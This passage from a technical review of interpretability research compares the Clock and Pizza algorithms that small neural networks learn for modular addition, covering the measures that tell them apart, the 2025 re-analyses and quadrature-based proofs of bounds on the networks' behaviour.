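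distance irrelevance = (mean standard deviation at fixed a − b) / (overall standard deviation).

The result is 0 if a − b determines the correct logit completely, and close to 1 if it has no influence.

| Measure | Ideal Pizza | Model A | Model B | Ideal Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 100% | 99.37% | 33.36% | 0% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0 | 0.17 | 0.85 | undefined |

Both measures separate the two models clearly, but Model A's high gradient symmetricity is largely built in. Constant attention gives the neurons the sum of the two vectors, so only the skip connection, which adds an extra copy of the vector for b, could make the gradients differ. The measure is more informative for networks with some working attention. Model B's gradient symmetricity of 33% is well above zero, so Model B is not an ideal Clock. That fits the original transformer, which also gets some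 of its products from ReLU neurons.

Distance irrelevance is undefined for an ideal Clock, because all its correct logits are equal and both standard deviations are zero. A high score therefore reflects imperfections that happen not to depend on a − b. It rules out the Pizza but does not show that the network implements the Clock. For example, Zhong and colleagues found that perceptrons mostly scored very high when they received the vectors for a and b concatenated rather than added. After circle isolation, however, the logit pattern of one such network resembled the Clock's without matching it.

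When the two measures conflict, Zhong and colleagues use low distance irrelevance to identify a Pizza and high gradient symmetricity to rule out a Clock. They describe a distance irrelevance of 0 to 0.4 as typical of Pizzas and 0.4 to 1 as typical of Clocks, but set the boundary at 0.6 in their main experiments. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues computed gradient symmetricity over every triple instead of 100 and found that neither measure always distinguishes constant from ordinary attention. They also argued that both kinds of network run the same algorithm.

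### Turning attention up gradually

Models A and B are the ends of a scale. To train networks in between, Zhong and colleagues replaced each head's attention matrix M by

r · M + (1 − r) · J,

where every entry of J is 1 and r is the attention rate. A rate of 0 gives constant attention and a rate of 1 gives ordinary attention. They trained one-layer networks of width 128 at random rates, one-layer networks with random widths between 32 and 512, and networks with two to four layers. Their map of the algorithms includes only the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs and had clean circular embeddings.

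At width 128, networks with low attention rates became Pizzas and those with high rates became Clocks, with a clear transition between them. Some networks near the transition may be hybrids that use the Clock method on one circle and the Pizza method on another. Wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become Clocks, and the boundary was nearly a straight line on a plot of attention rate against width.

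Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the balance between attention and the linear layers. A wider network has larger vectors and more neurons, but an attention head still assigns only one number to each token, so attention makes up a smaller part of what the network can do. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it separately.

The pattern also appeared with GELU instead of ReLU, with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and with an equals sign added to the input, as in the original transformer. The equals sign matters most for comparison with the 2023 result because it removes one difference between the two set-ups.

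The boundary suggests that a wide enough network should become a Pizza even with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers of width 1,024 at an attention rate of 1 and, "after several tries", obtained one with clean circles, a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 99.5%. This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that ordinary transformers always use the Clock, because its attention was unmodified. But this is only one network, eight times as wide as the original and selected from an unstated number of attempts, so it doesn't show how common such networks are.

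A network can also switch from one algorithm to the other during training. In a network with ordinary attention, the correct logits showed a Pizza-like dependence on a − b early in training, and this pattern faded as training went on. Whether a network is classified as Clock or Pizza can therefore depend on when training stops.

### Networks that fail the circle test

Many of the networks trained by Zhong and colleagues reached 100% accuracy on unseen pairs without the clean circles that the Clock and the Pizza both rely on. The researchers call these networks non-circular. Some plots of the networks' principal components show a line, and others show looping three-dimensional curves similar to Lissajous figures, which combine waves of different frequencies.

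To filter such networks out, they defined a measure called circularity. Each principal component of the embedding assigns one value to every number from 0 to 58. A Fourier transform splits the energy of these values (their summed squares) among the frequencies. Circularity is the largest share held by any single frequency, averaged over the first four components. A score of 100% means each of these components is one pure wave. Zhong and colleagues counted a network as circular if it scored at least 99.5%. Models A and B both scored about 99.8%.

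Only 34.31% of the one-layer networks passed. Among deeper networks, the figures were 9.95% with two layers, 11.55% with three and 6.08% with four.

The test is very strict. If three of the four components are perfect waves, the fourth can have at most 2% of its energy at other frequencies. A network with perfect circles can also fail, because principal component analysis ranks directions by variance, regardless of frequency. If two circles are the same size, any mixture of their directions is an equally valid choice of principal components, so a network with two perfect circles can score anywhere from 50% to 100%. 575-lab's networks have mixed principal components and would almost certainly fail for this reason.

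McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, offer a different explanation for non-circular embeddings. They plotted pairs of principal components from a network trained on addition mod 91 and saw circles when both components had the same frequency and Lissajous curves when the frequencies differed. They write that this answers all the open problems about non-circular embeddings. It does explain how a network with circular embeddings can produce plots with no circle in them. But the circularity test scores each component separately, so a network whose components are pure waves passes even if their frequencies differ. The explanation therefore does not cover the networks that failed the test.

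Some of those failures may be real departures from the Fourier representation. Even without any mixing of circles, a component whose values rise in a straight line, after a suitable reordering of the numbers, has only about 61% of its energy at its strongest frequency. Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms of non-circular networks for future work, so the share of failures that lack circles is unknown.

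The low pass rates are thus weaker evidence against the 2023 result than they appear. A network that fails the circularity test might still use some variation of Fourier multiplication, which is all that Nanda and colleagues claimed. The 34.31% figure also combines all the attention rates and widths, including the low rates at which Zhong and colleagues observed non-circular networks. They give no separate figure for ordinary attention at width 128, the setting closest to the original. They also used a different modulus, training fraction and weight decay.

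Going by the pass rates, the map of Clocks and Pizzas describes only about a third of the one-layer networks and leaves most of the deeper ones unclassified. The original evidence for deeper networks is also thin. In one of the five two-layer networks of Nanda and colleagues, the fit in the output directions averaged only 72%. A pure Pizza would reach 81%, so this result gives no reason to prefer the Clock.

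## A re-analysis that finds one algorithm in the Clock and Pizza networks

Two 2025 papers by overlapping groups of researchers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are not separate algorithms. In May, McCracken and colleagues described both as versions of one more general algorithm, which they also found in perceptrons. In December, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued that transformers with ordinary and constant attention learn nearly the same representations. Both papers accept that neurons work with waves of particular frequencies, but disagree with Zhong and colleagues about how networks combine the two inputs.

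McCracken and colleagues re-analyzed the released weights of Models A and B and extended the earlier work by training well over 100,000 new networks.

### Simple neurons and approximate cosets

As before, let θ, φ and ψ be the angles of a, b and a candidate answer c at one frequency. McCracken and colleagues call a neuron simple if its pre-activation is

cos(θ + α) + cos(φ + β)

and its output weight for c is a multiple of cos(ψ + α + β), where α and β are the neuron's phases. These are Gromov's weights with the phase condition built in. Gromov's neurons read the inputs directly, whereas this formula describes the combined effect of a trained embedding and a neuron's input weights, so it can also apply to transformers.

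Neurons at different frequencies look different when plotted against 0, 1, 2 and so on. When the numbers are instead put in the order they occur around the neuron's circle, every simple neuron becomes a wave of frequency 1. McCracken and colleagues did this for one neuron each from Model A, Model B and a perceptron, and the three curves looked alike.

Their general algorithm also uses cosets, which here are sets of numbers with the same remainder after division by a factor of the modulus. For addition mod 6, frequency 2 puts 0 and 3 at one point on the circle, 1 and 4 at another, and 2 and 5 at a third. These pairs are cosets, and a neuron at frequency 2 responds identically to both numbers in a pair.

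A prime modulus has no such overlaps. McCracken and colleagues show what replaces them by comparing two moduli at frequency 11:

- **Modulus 66.** Adding 6 to a number turns its point through exactly one full circle, so 0, 6, 12 and so on share a point. A neuron centred on 0 responds equally to all of them.
- **Modulus 67.** Adding 6 turns the point through 66/67 of a circle, which leaves it 5.4 degrees short of where it started. The neuron responds most strongly to 0, almost as strongly to 6 and 61, and slightly less to 12 and 55.

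A run of neighbours like 55, 61, 0, 6, 12 is an approximate coset. Suppose the phases of a neuron at modulus 67 make it respond most strongly to a = 10 and b = 20. It then raises the logit for 30 the most, and the logits for 24 and 36 almost as much. If a is 16 instead, the neuron still responds strongly, and the right answer, 36, is among those whose logits it raises.

McCracken and colleagues prove that simple neurons in the first layer activate only on approximate cosets, and that neurons in later layers activate on combinations of these cosets. This is a weak result because their definition of an approximate coset allows a run of almost any length. In the example at modulus 67, a single cosine centred on 0 is positive on 33 of the 67 numbers. They acknowledge in the proof that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. The evidence for their account must therefore come from how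 well the simple-neuron formula fits trained networks.

### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

The Chinese Remainder Theorem applies when a modulus is a product of factors that share no divisor other than 1, such as 91 = 7 × 13. A number mod 91 is then determined by its remainders mod 7 and mod 13. For example, the numbers that leave remainder 3 mod 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and those that leave remainder 10 mod 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. A network could use this method with just two frequencies, because frequency 13 places the numbers at seven points, one for each remainder mod 7, and frequency 7 places them at thirteen, one for each remainder mod 13.

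McCracken and colleagues initially expected networks with composite moduli to do this. Early results seemed to agree, but networks often learned only one frequency that gave exact cosets, alongside several that did not. The neurons at both kinds of frequency behaved alike. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the theorem into a template that also works for primes:

1. Take a set of frequencies whose number grows like the logarithm of P.
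2. At each frequency, use simple neurons with different phases to pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer.
3. Add up the neurons' contributions, so that the answer favoured at every frequency gets the highest logit.

The earlier example, 50 + 71 mod 113, fits this template because frequency 35 rules out a wrong answer that frequency 14 barely separates from the right one.

The evidence that networks approximate the exact theorem is mixed. Across 100,000 random seeds, perceptrons learned every frequency about equally often at modulus 91, just as they did at the prime modulus 89. At modulus 66, perceptrons and transformers all learned frequencies that give exact cosets more often than others. McCracken and colleagues count both results in their favour, taking the even spread as a sign that prime and composite moduli lead to the same solution, and the preference as a sign that networks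 approximate the exact theorem. But because their account fits both outcomes, it did not predict either. The size of the factors may explain the difference, because frequencies 22 and 33 leave only three and two points on the circle at modulus 66, and networks needed fewer neurons at those frequencies.

The frequencies in a network are also not independent. In the 100,000-seed runs, perceptrons that had learned frequency 2 were less likely to have learned 1 or 4. McCracken and colleagues suggest that such related frequencies would support the same wrong answers. In Model A, by contrast, each main circle has a weaker circle at twice its frequency.

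### How many frequencies a network needs

The logarithm in the template comes from a calculation with m random frequencies of equal weight. Let δ be the required gap between the right answer and every wrong one, per frequency, and let ρ be the required probability of achieving that gap. McCracken and colleagues find that the following is enough:

m > (2 ln P − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

The number of frequencies needed grows slowly with P because each extra frequency makes any particular wrong answer much less likely to stay close to the right one, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to P.

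With ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, the condition simplifies to m > ln P. At P = 113 this requires five frequencies, the same number found in the original transformer. The match depends on the chosen values, since requiring a 99% probability raises the number to nine. McCracken and colleagues call the calculation a heuristic because it replaces cosines with parabolas and uses other approximations. The logarithmic growth doesn't depend on these approximations, because Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, also gives it, though it requires about 13 frequencies at P = 113 for the same δ and ρ.

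This calculation shows how many frequencies are enough, not how many a network will learn. Perceptrons with one hidden layer and no embedding learn about P/2 frequencies, as Gromov's formula and the margin theorem suggest. The perceptron of He and colleagues, which covered all 11 frequencies at modulus 23, fits this pattern. At moduli 59 to 66, McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trained embedding or a second hidden layer cut the number to a handful. This helps explain why the transformers of Nanda and colleagues used so few frequencies despite having only one layer of neurons.

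McCracken and colleagues do not know why the drop occurs. Lack of room in the embedding cannot be the reason, because each frequency needs at most two dimensions, so all the frequencies at modulus 66 would fit in 66 of the embedding's 128 dimensions. Weight decay may partly explain the drop, because penalising two matrices that are multiplied together favours a low-rank product, and fewer frequencies mean a lower rank.

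They also counted frequencies for moduli from 3 to 4,999 in perceptrons and from 7 to 4,013 in transformers. Logarithmic curves fit the counts very well for perceptrons and for both kinds of attention. At P = 4,999, ln P is 8.5, far below P/2, which is about 2,500. They also tested modulus 113, but trained on 6,780 of the 12,769 pairs (about 53%) instead of the original 30%.

At the smallest moduli, the training set was the whole addition table, so those runs don't test generalisation. The published settings also appear to contain a copying error. The training-set sizes listed for transformers at moduli 64, 128, 256 and 310 are the same as those at 7, 17, 27 and 59, so modulus 64 is listed with only 49 training pairs.

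Wider and deeper networks tended to learn even fewer frequencies. But the deeper ones had lower losses and larger margins, so the number of frequencies alone does not determine how well a network separates the answers.

### Replacing neurons with the formula

The best evidence for simple neurons is that networks usually stay accurate when their pre-activations are replaced with values from a fitted formula. McCracken and colleagues tested this on networks with one to four layers, using ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. For most combinations, all ten networks kept 100% accuracy after the replacement.

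Sums of one wave in a and one in b were enough at every depth in perceptrons, but only in the first layer of transformers. Later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b. This qualification is important because the Clock's multiplication produces such waves. The replacement test shows that first-layer pre-activations are close enough to the formula to preserve the answers, but it doesn't rule out other components.

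The fit was also better in wider networks. For addition modulo 59, McCracken and colleagues trained 500 networks of each architecture at each of four widths, from 512 to about 16,000 neurons. At smaller widths, some neurons had a noticeable second frequency, which faded as the width increased. The original transformer had 512 neurons, the smallest of these widths.

Some neurons did not fit the formula. These "fine-tuning" neurons combine several multiples of a base frequency, such as 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42 at modulus 91. They appeared in about a quarter of runs. In one network that McCracken and colleagues examined, deleting a whole group of four such neurons barely affected accuracy.

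A close fit does not show that the task requires cosines. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* proves that three idealised ReLU perceptrons, which use cosines, square waves or a mixture of the two, all reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows to infinity.

### Equal phases give a disc, independent phases a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped neurons by frequency and treated each group's pre-activations on a pair (a, b) as the coordinates of a point. At modulus 59 there are 3,481 pairs, so each group produces a cloud of 3,481 points. The shape of this cloud depends on the neurons' phases.

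If α = β in every neuron, each pre-activation equals

(cos θ + cos φ) cos α − (sin θ + sin φ) sin α.

The inputs appear only through cos θ + cos φ and sin θ + sin φ, the coordinates of the vector sum of the two circle points. The cloud is therefore flat and fills a disc, however many neurons there are. The Pizza algorithm starts from the same vector sum.

If α and β are independent, the neurons together preserve cos θ, sin θ, cos φ and sin φ. The cloud is then a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with one circular direction for each input. The disc is a flattened version of this torus in which (a, b) and (b, a) land on the same point.

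The phases also determine how a network handles inputs on opposite sides of the circle. Every simple neuron's pre-activation contains the factor cos((θ − φ + α − β)/2). With equal phases, this factor is the same in every neuron and is zero for opposite inputs, which is the Pizza's weakness. With different phases, the factor is zero for different pairs in different neurons, so a pair that zeroes one neuron's pre-activation can still activate others. If the phases are fully independent, the dependence on a − b averages out, which is how Wang and colleagues obtained the Clock's score from ReLU neurons.

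The theorem covers phases that are exactly equal or fully independent, but trained networks can lie between these extremes. Even a small spread in α − β brings in all four coordinates, producing a very thin torus that is hard to distinguish from a disc. The distance between the phases in trained networks therefore matters.

### Phases in the trained networks

To measure this, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained four architectures with one layer of neurons: a perceptron that adds the vectors for a and b, a perceptron that concatenates them, a transformer with constant attention, and a transformer with ordinary attention. The main text describes 703 networks across the four architectures, but the appendix states twice that there were 703 of each. The appendix is more explicit, so the total was probably 2,812.

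For each neuron, they relabelled the numbers so that its frequency was 1, then recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. A simple neuron with equal phases responds most strongly when a = b. In the network that adds the vectors, the recorded pairs lay exactly on the diagonal a = b. They spread a little around the diagonal in the network with constant attention, slightly more with ordinary attention, and much more with concatenation.

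They compared these distributions using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions and, in the form used here, cannot exceed about 1.41. The discrepancy between the two types of attention was small, at 0.0237 for the strongest activation and 0.0181 for a version based on each neuron's average position. A table in the appendix gives 0.0338 and 0.0210, also small, for what appear to be the same comparisons.

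Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also calculated the discrepancy for the two measures that Zhong and colleagues used to separate Clocks from Pizzas:

| Networks compared | Strongest activation | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Added inputs and constant attention | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Added inputs and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
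| Constant attention and concatenated inputs | 0.199 | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| Ordinary attention and concatenated inputs | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Added and concatenated inputs | 0.289 | 1.347 | 1.249 |

The two types of attention are the closest pair on all three measures. But the appendix's claim that the older measures again show only a small distance between them is too strong. The distance in gradient symmetricity is 0.775, over half the maximum, and the appendix's table labels it a very strong difference. On all three measures, ordinary attention is also closer to concatenated inputs than constant attention is, as expected if ordinary attention lets a network treat its two inputs somewhat differently.

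These values measure how reliably two sets of networks differ, not how large the difference is. The calculation adjusts to the spread of the data, so two narrow distributions can get a high value even if their averages are close. This probably explains the 1.273 between constant attention and added inputs, since constant attention adds the two vectors. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues instead conclude in the appendix that the transformers are "far from vector addition". That is hard to reconcile with their main text, which describes these transformers as nearly the same as the perceptron that adds its inputs.

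They also argue that the older measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, only detect whether a network's neurons have different phases for the two inputs. This fits the scores of networks with added inputs and networks with concatenated inputs, which fall at opposite extremes. Networks with ordinary attention scored across a wide range in between, which is compatible with the finding of Zhong and colleagues that ordinary attention can produce either a Clock or a Pizza.

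### Holes in the learned shapes

Another test compares shapes by their Betti numbers, which count separate pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. A disc has Betti numbers 1, 0, 0, a circle has 1, 1, 0 and a torus has 1, 2, 1. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues estimated these numbers with persistent homology, which connects nearby points at increasing distances and records which holes last. They used 100 seeds for each model, at depths of one to three layers.

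In the first layer, both types of attention and the perceptron with added inputs mostly gave discs, while the concatenated perceptron gave a torus. In later layers, the first three architectures gave discs or circles, and the concatenated perceptron changed directly from a torus to a circle. The two types of attention gave almost identical results, although ordinary attention gave fewer discs in the later layers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report a disc in the Clock checkpoint that Zhong and colleagues released, so the finding extends beyond their own training runs.

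The first-layer result is more informative than the final circle, because any network whose logits depend mainly on a + b will produce a circle or a ring at one frequency, whichever method it uses.

Persistent homology can also miss small holes. It classified some logits as discs, but every case that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked by hand had a narrow hole. The same problem could affect the first layer. If the phases differ only slightly, the points for (a, b) and (b, a) are close together, and a thin torus looks like a disc. The Betti numbers therefore show that ordinary attention usually leaves the phases nearly equal, but not that the difference has no effect.

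*The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, a short workshop abstract by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reaches the stronger conclusion that Clock and Pizza circuits have equivalent topology and geometry and "are thus equivalent representations". Even if the representations are equivalent, the networks may compute them in different ways.

### Does ordinary attention still multiply?

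The evidence suggests that networks with ordinary attention usually begin with something close to vector addition, and that few if any are pure Clocks. The original transformer was not a pure Clock either, because only two of its four heads multiplied and its ReLU neurons supplied many of the products. The evidence does not establish the broader claim that the two types of attention lead to the same algorithm. If they did, the Clock would not be a distinct method that ordinary transformers learn.

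Another workshop abstract, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, describes first-layer neurons as sums of one wave in a and one in b. It contrasts this with the 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues, which it says found products of waves in all neurons. The simple-neuron formula describes a neuron's pre-activation, whereas Nanda and colleagues fitted their formula to the output after ReLU. Applying ReLU to a sum of waves creates products of waves, so both descriptions can be true of the same neuron.

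The original network nevertheless contains a neuron that is not simple. A simple neuron's output stays the same if either θ + α or φ + β changes sign, so its waves in a + b and a − b must be equally large, whatever activation function it uses. In the neuron that Nanda and Lieberum described, the wave in a + b has size 43 and the wave in a − b has size 14. Its pre-activation must therefore contain something besides two cosines, most plausibly products formed by attention. Even if these products are small enough that the simple-neuron formula explains most of the pre-activation's variance, they could still make the unwanted wave in a − b much smaller.

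Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report a similar effect in their own transformers. With ordinary attention, some first-layer neurons combine the simple form with a wave in the sum at the same frequency. They describe attention as a non-linearity too weak to make every neuron combine the two. Their phase measurements would not reveal the wave in the sum, because they estimate the phases by assuming that neurons have only the simple form.

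The outputs of the original network and Model B also differ from those of a pure Pizza. A network that starts from a disc can still produce such outputs if products from attention, small phase differences or extra circles at doubled frequencies compensate for the weak pairs. The clearest match to the Clock's score may come from the concatenated perceptron, whose logits Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found to be almost independent of a − b. The Clock's output therefore occurs in practice, even in a network without attention to perform multiplication.

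The training conditions also limit the comparison. The phase and Betti results all come from networks trained on 90% of the pairs for modulus 59, whereas the original network was trained on 30% of the pairs for modulus 113. For ordinary attention, the penalty on large weights was 0.000025, far below the weight decay of 2 that Zhong and colleagues used, though the two values may not act on the weights in the same way. The settings list 1,024 neurons per layer, twice as many as in the original, but a later passage of the appendix gives 512. If 1,024 is correct, the extra neurons may have favoured the Pizza, because Zhong and colleagues found that wider networks needed more attention to become Clocks. The result is good evidence that ordinary attention does not always lead to a Clock, but it cannot show what the original training setup produces.

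### One template or two algorithms

The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem template requires a network to combine evidence from several frequencies, each of which narrows down the answer. An exact Clock with five frequencies would do that, and so would an exact Pizza, so the template cannot distinguish them. It may cover every network because it leaves out the point in dispute, and a network's fit to it is little evidence about whether that network multiplies its inputs.

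McCracken and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They compare the template to breadth-first search, which explores a set of connected points by visiting the nearest ones first. Two programs can carry out the same search even if one uses a linked list and the other a queue. Similarly, they write, "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features that the template needs. On this view, the disagreement with Zhong and colleagues is largely about the word "algorithm", which earlier researchers used for the computation at one frequency and McCracken and colleagues use for the strategy of the whole network.

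This is a reasonable use of the word, but it still allows Clocks and Pizzas to differ in how they combine the inputs. McCracken and colleagues concede more in an appendix, using a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves from the procedure it follows and from its physical form. McCracken and colleagues place their shared solution at the level of the problem, although the Clock and the Pizza are different procedures.

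Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose instead that every architecture approximates the same map from a torus to a circle, and that the architectures differ only in the intermediate steps. The map takes the coordinates of a and b to the coordinates of their sum. This is the Clock's formula, but it is also just addition written in terms of circles, so every network that adds correctly on circles must reproduce it at the whole-number inputs. The Clock and the Pizza differ in exactly those intermediate steps, so a shared map does not remove the distinction between them.

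The stronger part of their case is the measurement that the first layers of the two transformers are nearly the same. This is a factual challenge to the sharp division drawn by Zhong and colleagues, and it holds however "algorithm" is defined. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues give perhaps the most useful description in the *Unifying* abstract, where they describe both kinds of transformer as having Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like waves in later layers and in the logits. In this description, "Pizza" and "Clock" are stages that one network can contain, and networks can differ in how much attention contributes.

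### Later use of the two names

McCracken and colleagues published their paper at NeurIPS 2025, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues presented theirs at ICLR 2026. No one appears to have published a direct rebuttal of either, but other researchers have not consistently adopted the new account. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), which studies modular multiplication, credits McCracken and colleagues with unifying all known addition algorithms, but also cites the Clock and the Pizza as proof that one task can have several algorithmic solutions. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the original transformer as using the Clock.

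Sager and colleagues still use distance irrelevance and repeat the rule that a value below 0.6 indicates a Pizza. Their networks at modulus 31 scored between 0.976 and 0.990 for every seed and learning rule they tried, so none is a Pizza by the 0.6 threshold. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right about what the measure detects, these scores show only that the neurons have different phases for the two inputs.

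## What the ReLU neurons compute, and how much of it can be proved

In the original transformer, ReLU neurons compute many of the products of waves, and in a Pizza they perform all the non-linear computation. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues could read the cosines and sines of the sum off the neurons' outputs, but did not derive how the neurons produce them. In December 2024 Yip and colleagues supplied most of the missing derivation for Pizza-type networks. One of them, Lawrence Chan, is also the second author of the 2023 paper, so the work is not an outside check.

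They trained transformers on addition mod 59, with constant attention, 512 ReLU neurons and 80% of the pairs as training data. This setup is close to Model A of Zhong and colleagues, but with a weight decay of 0.01 instead of 2. The key frequencies in their main example are 12, 18, 21 and 22.

### One phase per neuron

Nearly every neuron works mainly at one frequency. Let θ, φ and ψ again be the angles of a, b and a candidate answer c at that frequency, and let α be the neuron's phase.

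1. **Input.** Constant attention averages the two inputs, so the neuron receives
   ½ cos(θ + α) + ½ cos(φ + α) = cos((θ − φ)/2) · cos((θ + φ)/2 + α).
2. **ReLU.** The first factor is the same for every neuron at this frequency, so it only rescales the total. The ReLU keeps the second factor where it is positive.
3. **Output.** The neuron's weight for c is proportional to cos(ψ + 2α), which has twice the input phase.
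4. **Sum.** With many neurons whose phases cover the circle, the total approximates an integral over α.

The integral has an exact value. Over one full turn of α,

∫ ReLU(cos((θ + φ)/2 + α)) · cos(ψ + 2α) dα = ⅔ cos(θ + φ − ψ).

As a function of α, the ReLU's output is a row of bumps, which is the sum of a constant and waves that repeat once, twice, four times and so on per turn. The output weight repeats twice per turn, so its product with the constant or with any wave of a different frequency averages to zero. Only the twice-per-turn wave remains, and its angle contains θ + φ rather than (θ + φ)/2.

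If the first factor in step 1 is negative, the ReLU keeps the opposite half of the circle. This amounts to shifting α by half a turn, which leaves cos(ψ + 2α) unchanged. The result is therefore multiplied by |cos((θ − φ)/2)|, which gives the Pizza's logit formula.

Numerical integration, or quadrature, approximates the integral of a curve by a weighted sum of the curve's values. Each neuron contributes one rectangle. Its height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase, and its width comes from the size of the neuron's weights.

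### Six neurons, then forty-eight

Take a = b = c = 0, so that all three angles are zero and the integral is ⅔, or 0.667. Six evenly spaced neurons give these heights:

| Phase | ReLU output | Output weight | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| 120°, 180°, 240° | 0 | – | 0 |
| 300° | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The heights add up to 0.5. Each rectangle is a sixth of a turn wide, or 1.047 radians, so the total area is 0.524. More neurons bring it closer to the true value:

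| Neurons | Area | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.524 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.715 | 7% |
| 24 | 0.678 | 1.7% |
| 48 | 0.670 | 0.4% |

Five neurons do better than six, with an area of 0.628 and an error of 6%. With an odd number, no two phases are exactly opposite, so no neuron duplicates another. Five evenly spaced neurons misplace the peak by at most about 1.5 degrees for any inputs. For addition mod 67, neighbouring answers are 5.4 degrees apart, so the nearest answer is still the right one. This explains how the five-neuron network that Pearce and colleagues trained could be perfectly accurate.

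### Phases in the trained networks

In the main example, the output phases at frequency 12 are almost exactly double the input phases (R² above 0.99). The gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, which implies about 116 neurons. The gaps have a standard deviation of 0.049, nearly as large as their mean, so the phases look much like points placed at random on a circle, although Yip and colleagues call them roughly uniform.

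The measured integration error at this frequency is 5%. By the calculation above, 116 evenly spaced neurons would have an error below 0.1%, while equally weighted neurons at random phases would typically be off by 20% or more. Training therefore seems to adjust the weights to make up for uneven spacing, though how it does so is unexplained.

Of 151 networks trained with different seeds, 100 had the same main frequency at the input and output of every neuron. These 100 networks contained 358 groups of neurons, one for each key frequency in each network. In 82% of the groups, the integration error was below 12% of the integral's average size. This test excluded the other 51 networks, although in 27 of them the input and output frequencies differed in fewer than ten neurons.

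He and colleagues later found the same ingredients in their perceptron for addition mod 23. Besides the doubled phases, they checked the averages of cos(mα) and sin(mα) within a frequency group for m from 1 to 4. All were close to zero, as they must be for the main unwanted waves to cancel. They describe the result as majority voting among neurons, but the calculation is much the same.

### What a guaranteed bound is

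A guaranteed bound is a limit on a network's behaviour that is computed from its weights and proved to hold across all inputs, such as a proof that the network answers at least 95% of all possible questions correctly. Running the network on every input always gives the best possible bound, but it requires no understanding of how the network works and quickly takes too much computation as the input space grows.

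An explanation should reduce the computation a proof needs. If a network's output depends only on a + b, for instance, one check can cover every pair with the same sum. Real networks never match an explanation exactly, so the proof also has to use the worst possible value for everything unexplained. A wrong or incomplete explanation therefore leads to a weak bound or a proof that needs a lot of computation.

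Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), a team that includes all four researchers from the quadrature study, developed this standard in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 16.8 million possible inputs. Checking every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used part of their explanation guaranteed 95.3% with about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer. A proof that used more of it needed 2²¹ operations but guaranteed only 70.2%. The main obstacle was small unexplained errors, which grow quickly when a proof must assume they combine in the worst way.

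### The bounds for the Pizza network

For the quadrature account, the bound is on the difference between the neurons' sum and the exact integral. The slope of the curve is never more than 2, so within each rectangle the curve can differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these differences takes one pass through the neurons, and the result holds for every a, b and c. Yip and colleagues then add an allowance for output phases that are not exactly double the input phases.

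| Frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to the integral's average size. Replacing the integral with zero would give an error of 100%, so any bound below that is somewhat informative. The median bound in the other networks that fit the account was 47%.

These bounds are roughly 11 to 16 times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues attribute much of the gap to errors that partly cancel when rectangles overlap on one part of the circle and leave space on the next. They found no efficient way to include this cancellation in the proof.

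The bounds also don't guarantee any correct answers. An error of 48% could move the peak on one circle by nearly three places, and an error of 70% could move it by about four. A guarantee for the whole network would also have to cover the biases and the skip connection around the neurons, which Yip and colleagues leave to future work. The saving in computation has little practical value here, since a computer can check all 3,481 pairs mod 59 almost instantly.

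### A Pizza whose output looks like a Clock's

The proved bounds cover only the absolute-value half of each ReLU, ½|x|. The linear half, ½x, contributes nothing to the integral, so it might seem safe to ignore. But the fits to the logits show that it matters:

| Part of the network's output | R² of the Pizza formula | R² of the Clock formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute-value half only | 0.99 | 0.85 |
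| Full logits | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The absolute-value half computes a nearly perfect Pizza, but the complete output is closer to a Clock. The difference comes from a weaker second wave in each neuron, usually at twice the main frequency. Its phase is 2α plus half a turn, so it varies with α at the same rate as the output weight and does not cancel when the neurons are summed. It adds a multiple of −cos(θ − φ) · cos(θ + φ − ψ) to the logits, which is the same correction for opposite inputs that the accompanying circles supply in Model A. If this term is 0.37 times as strong as the Pizza term, the two formulas should have R² values of 0.86 and 0.985, which almost exactly match the measured values.

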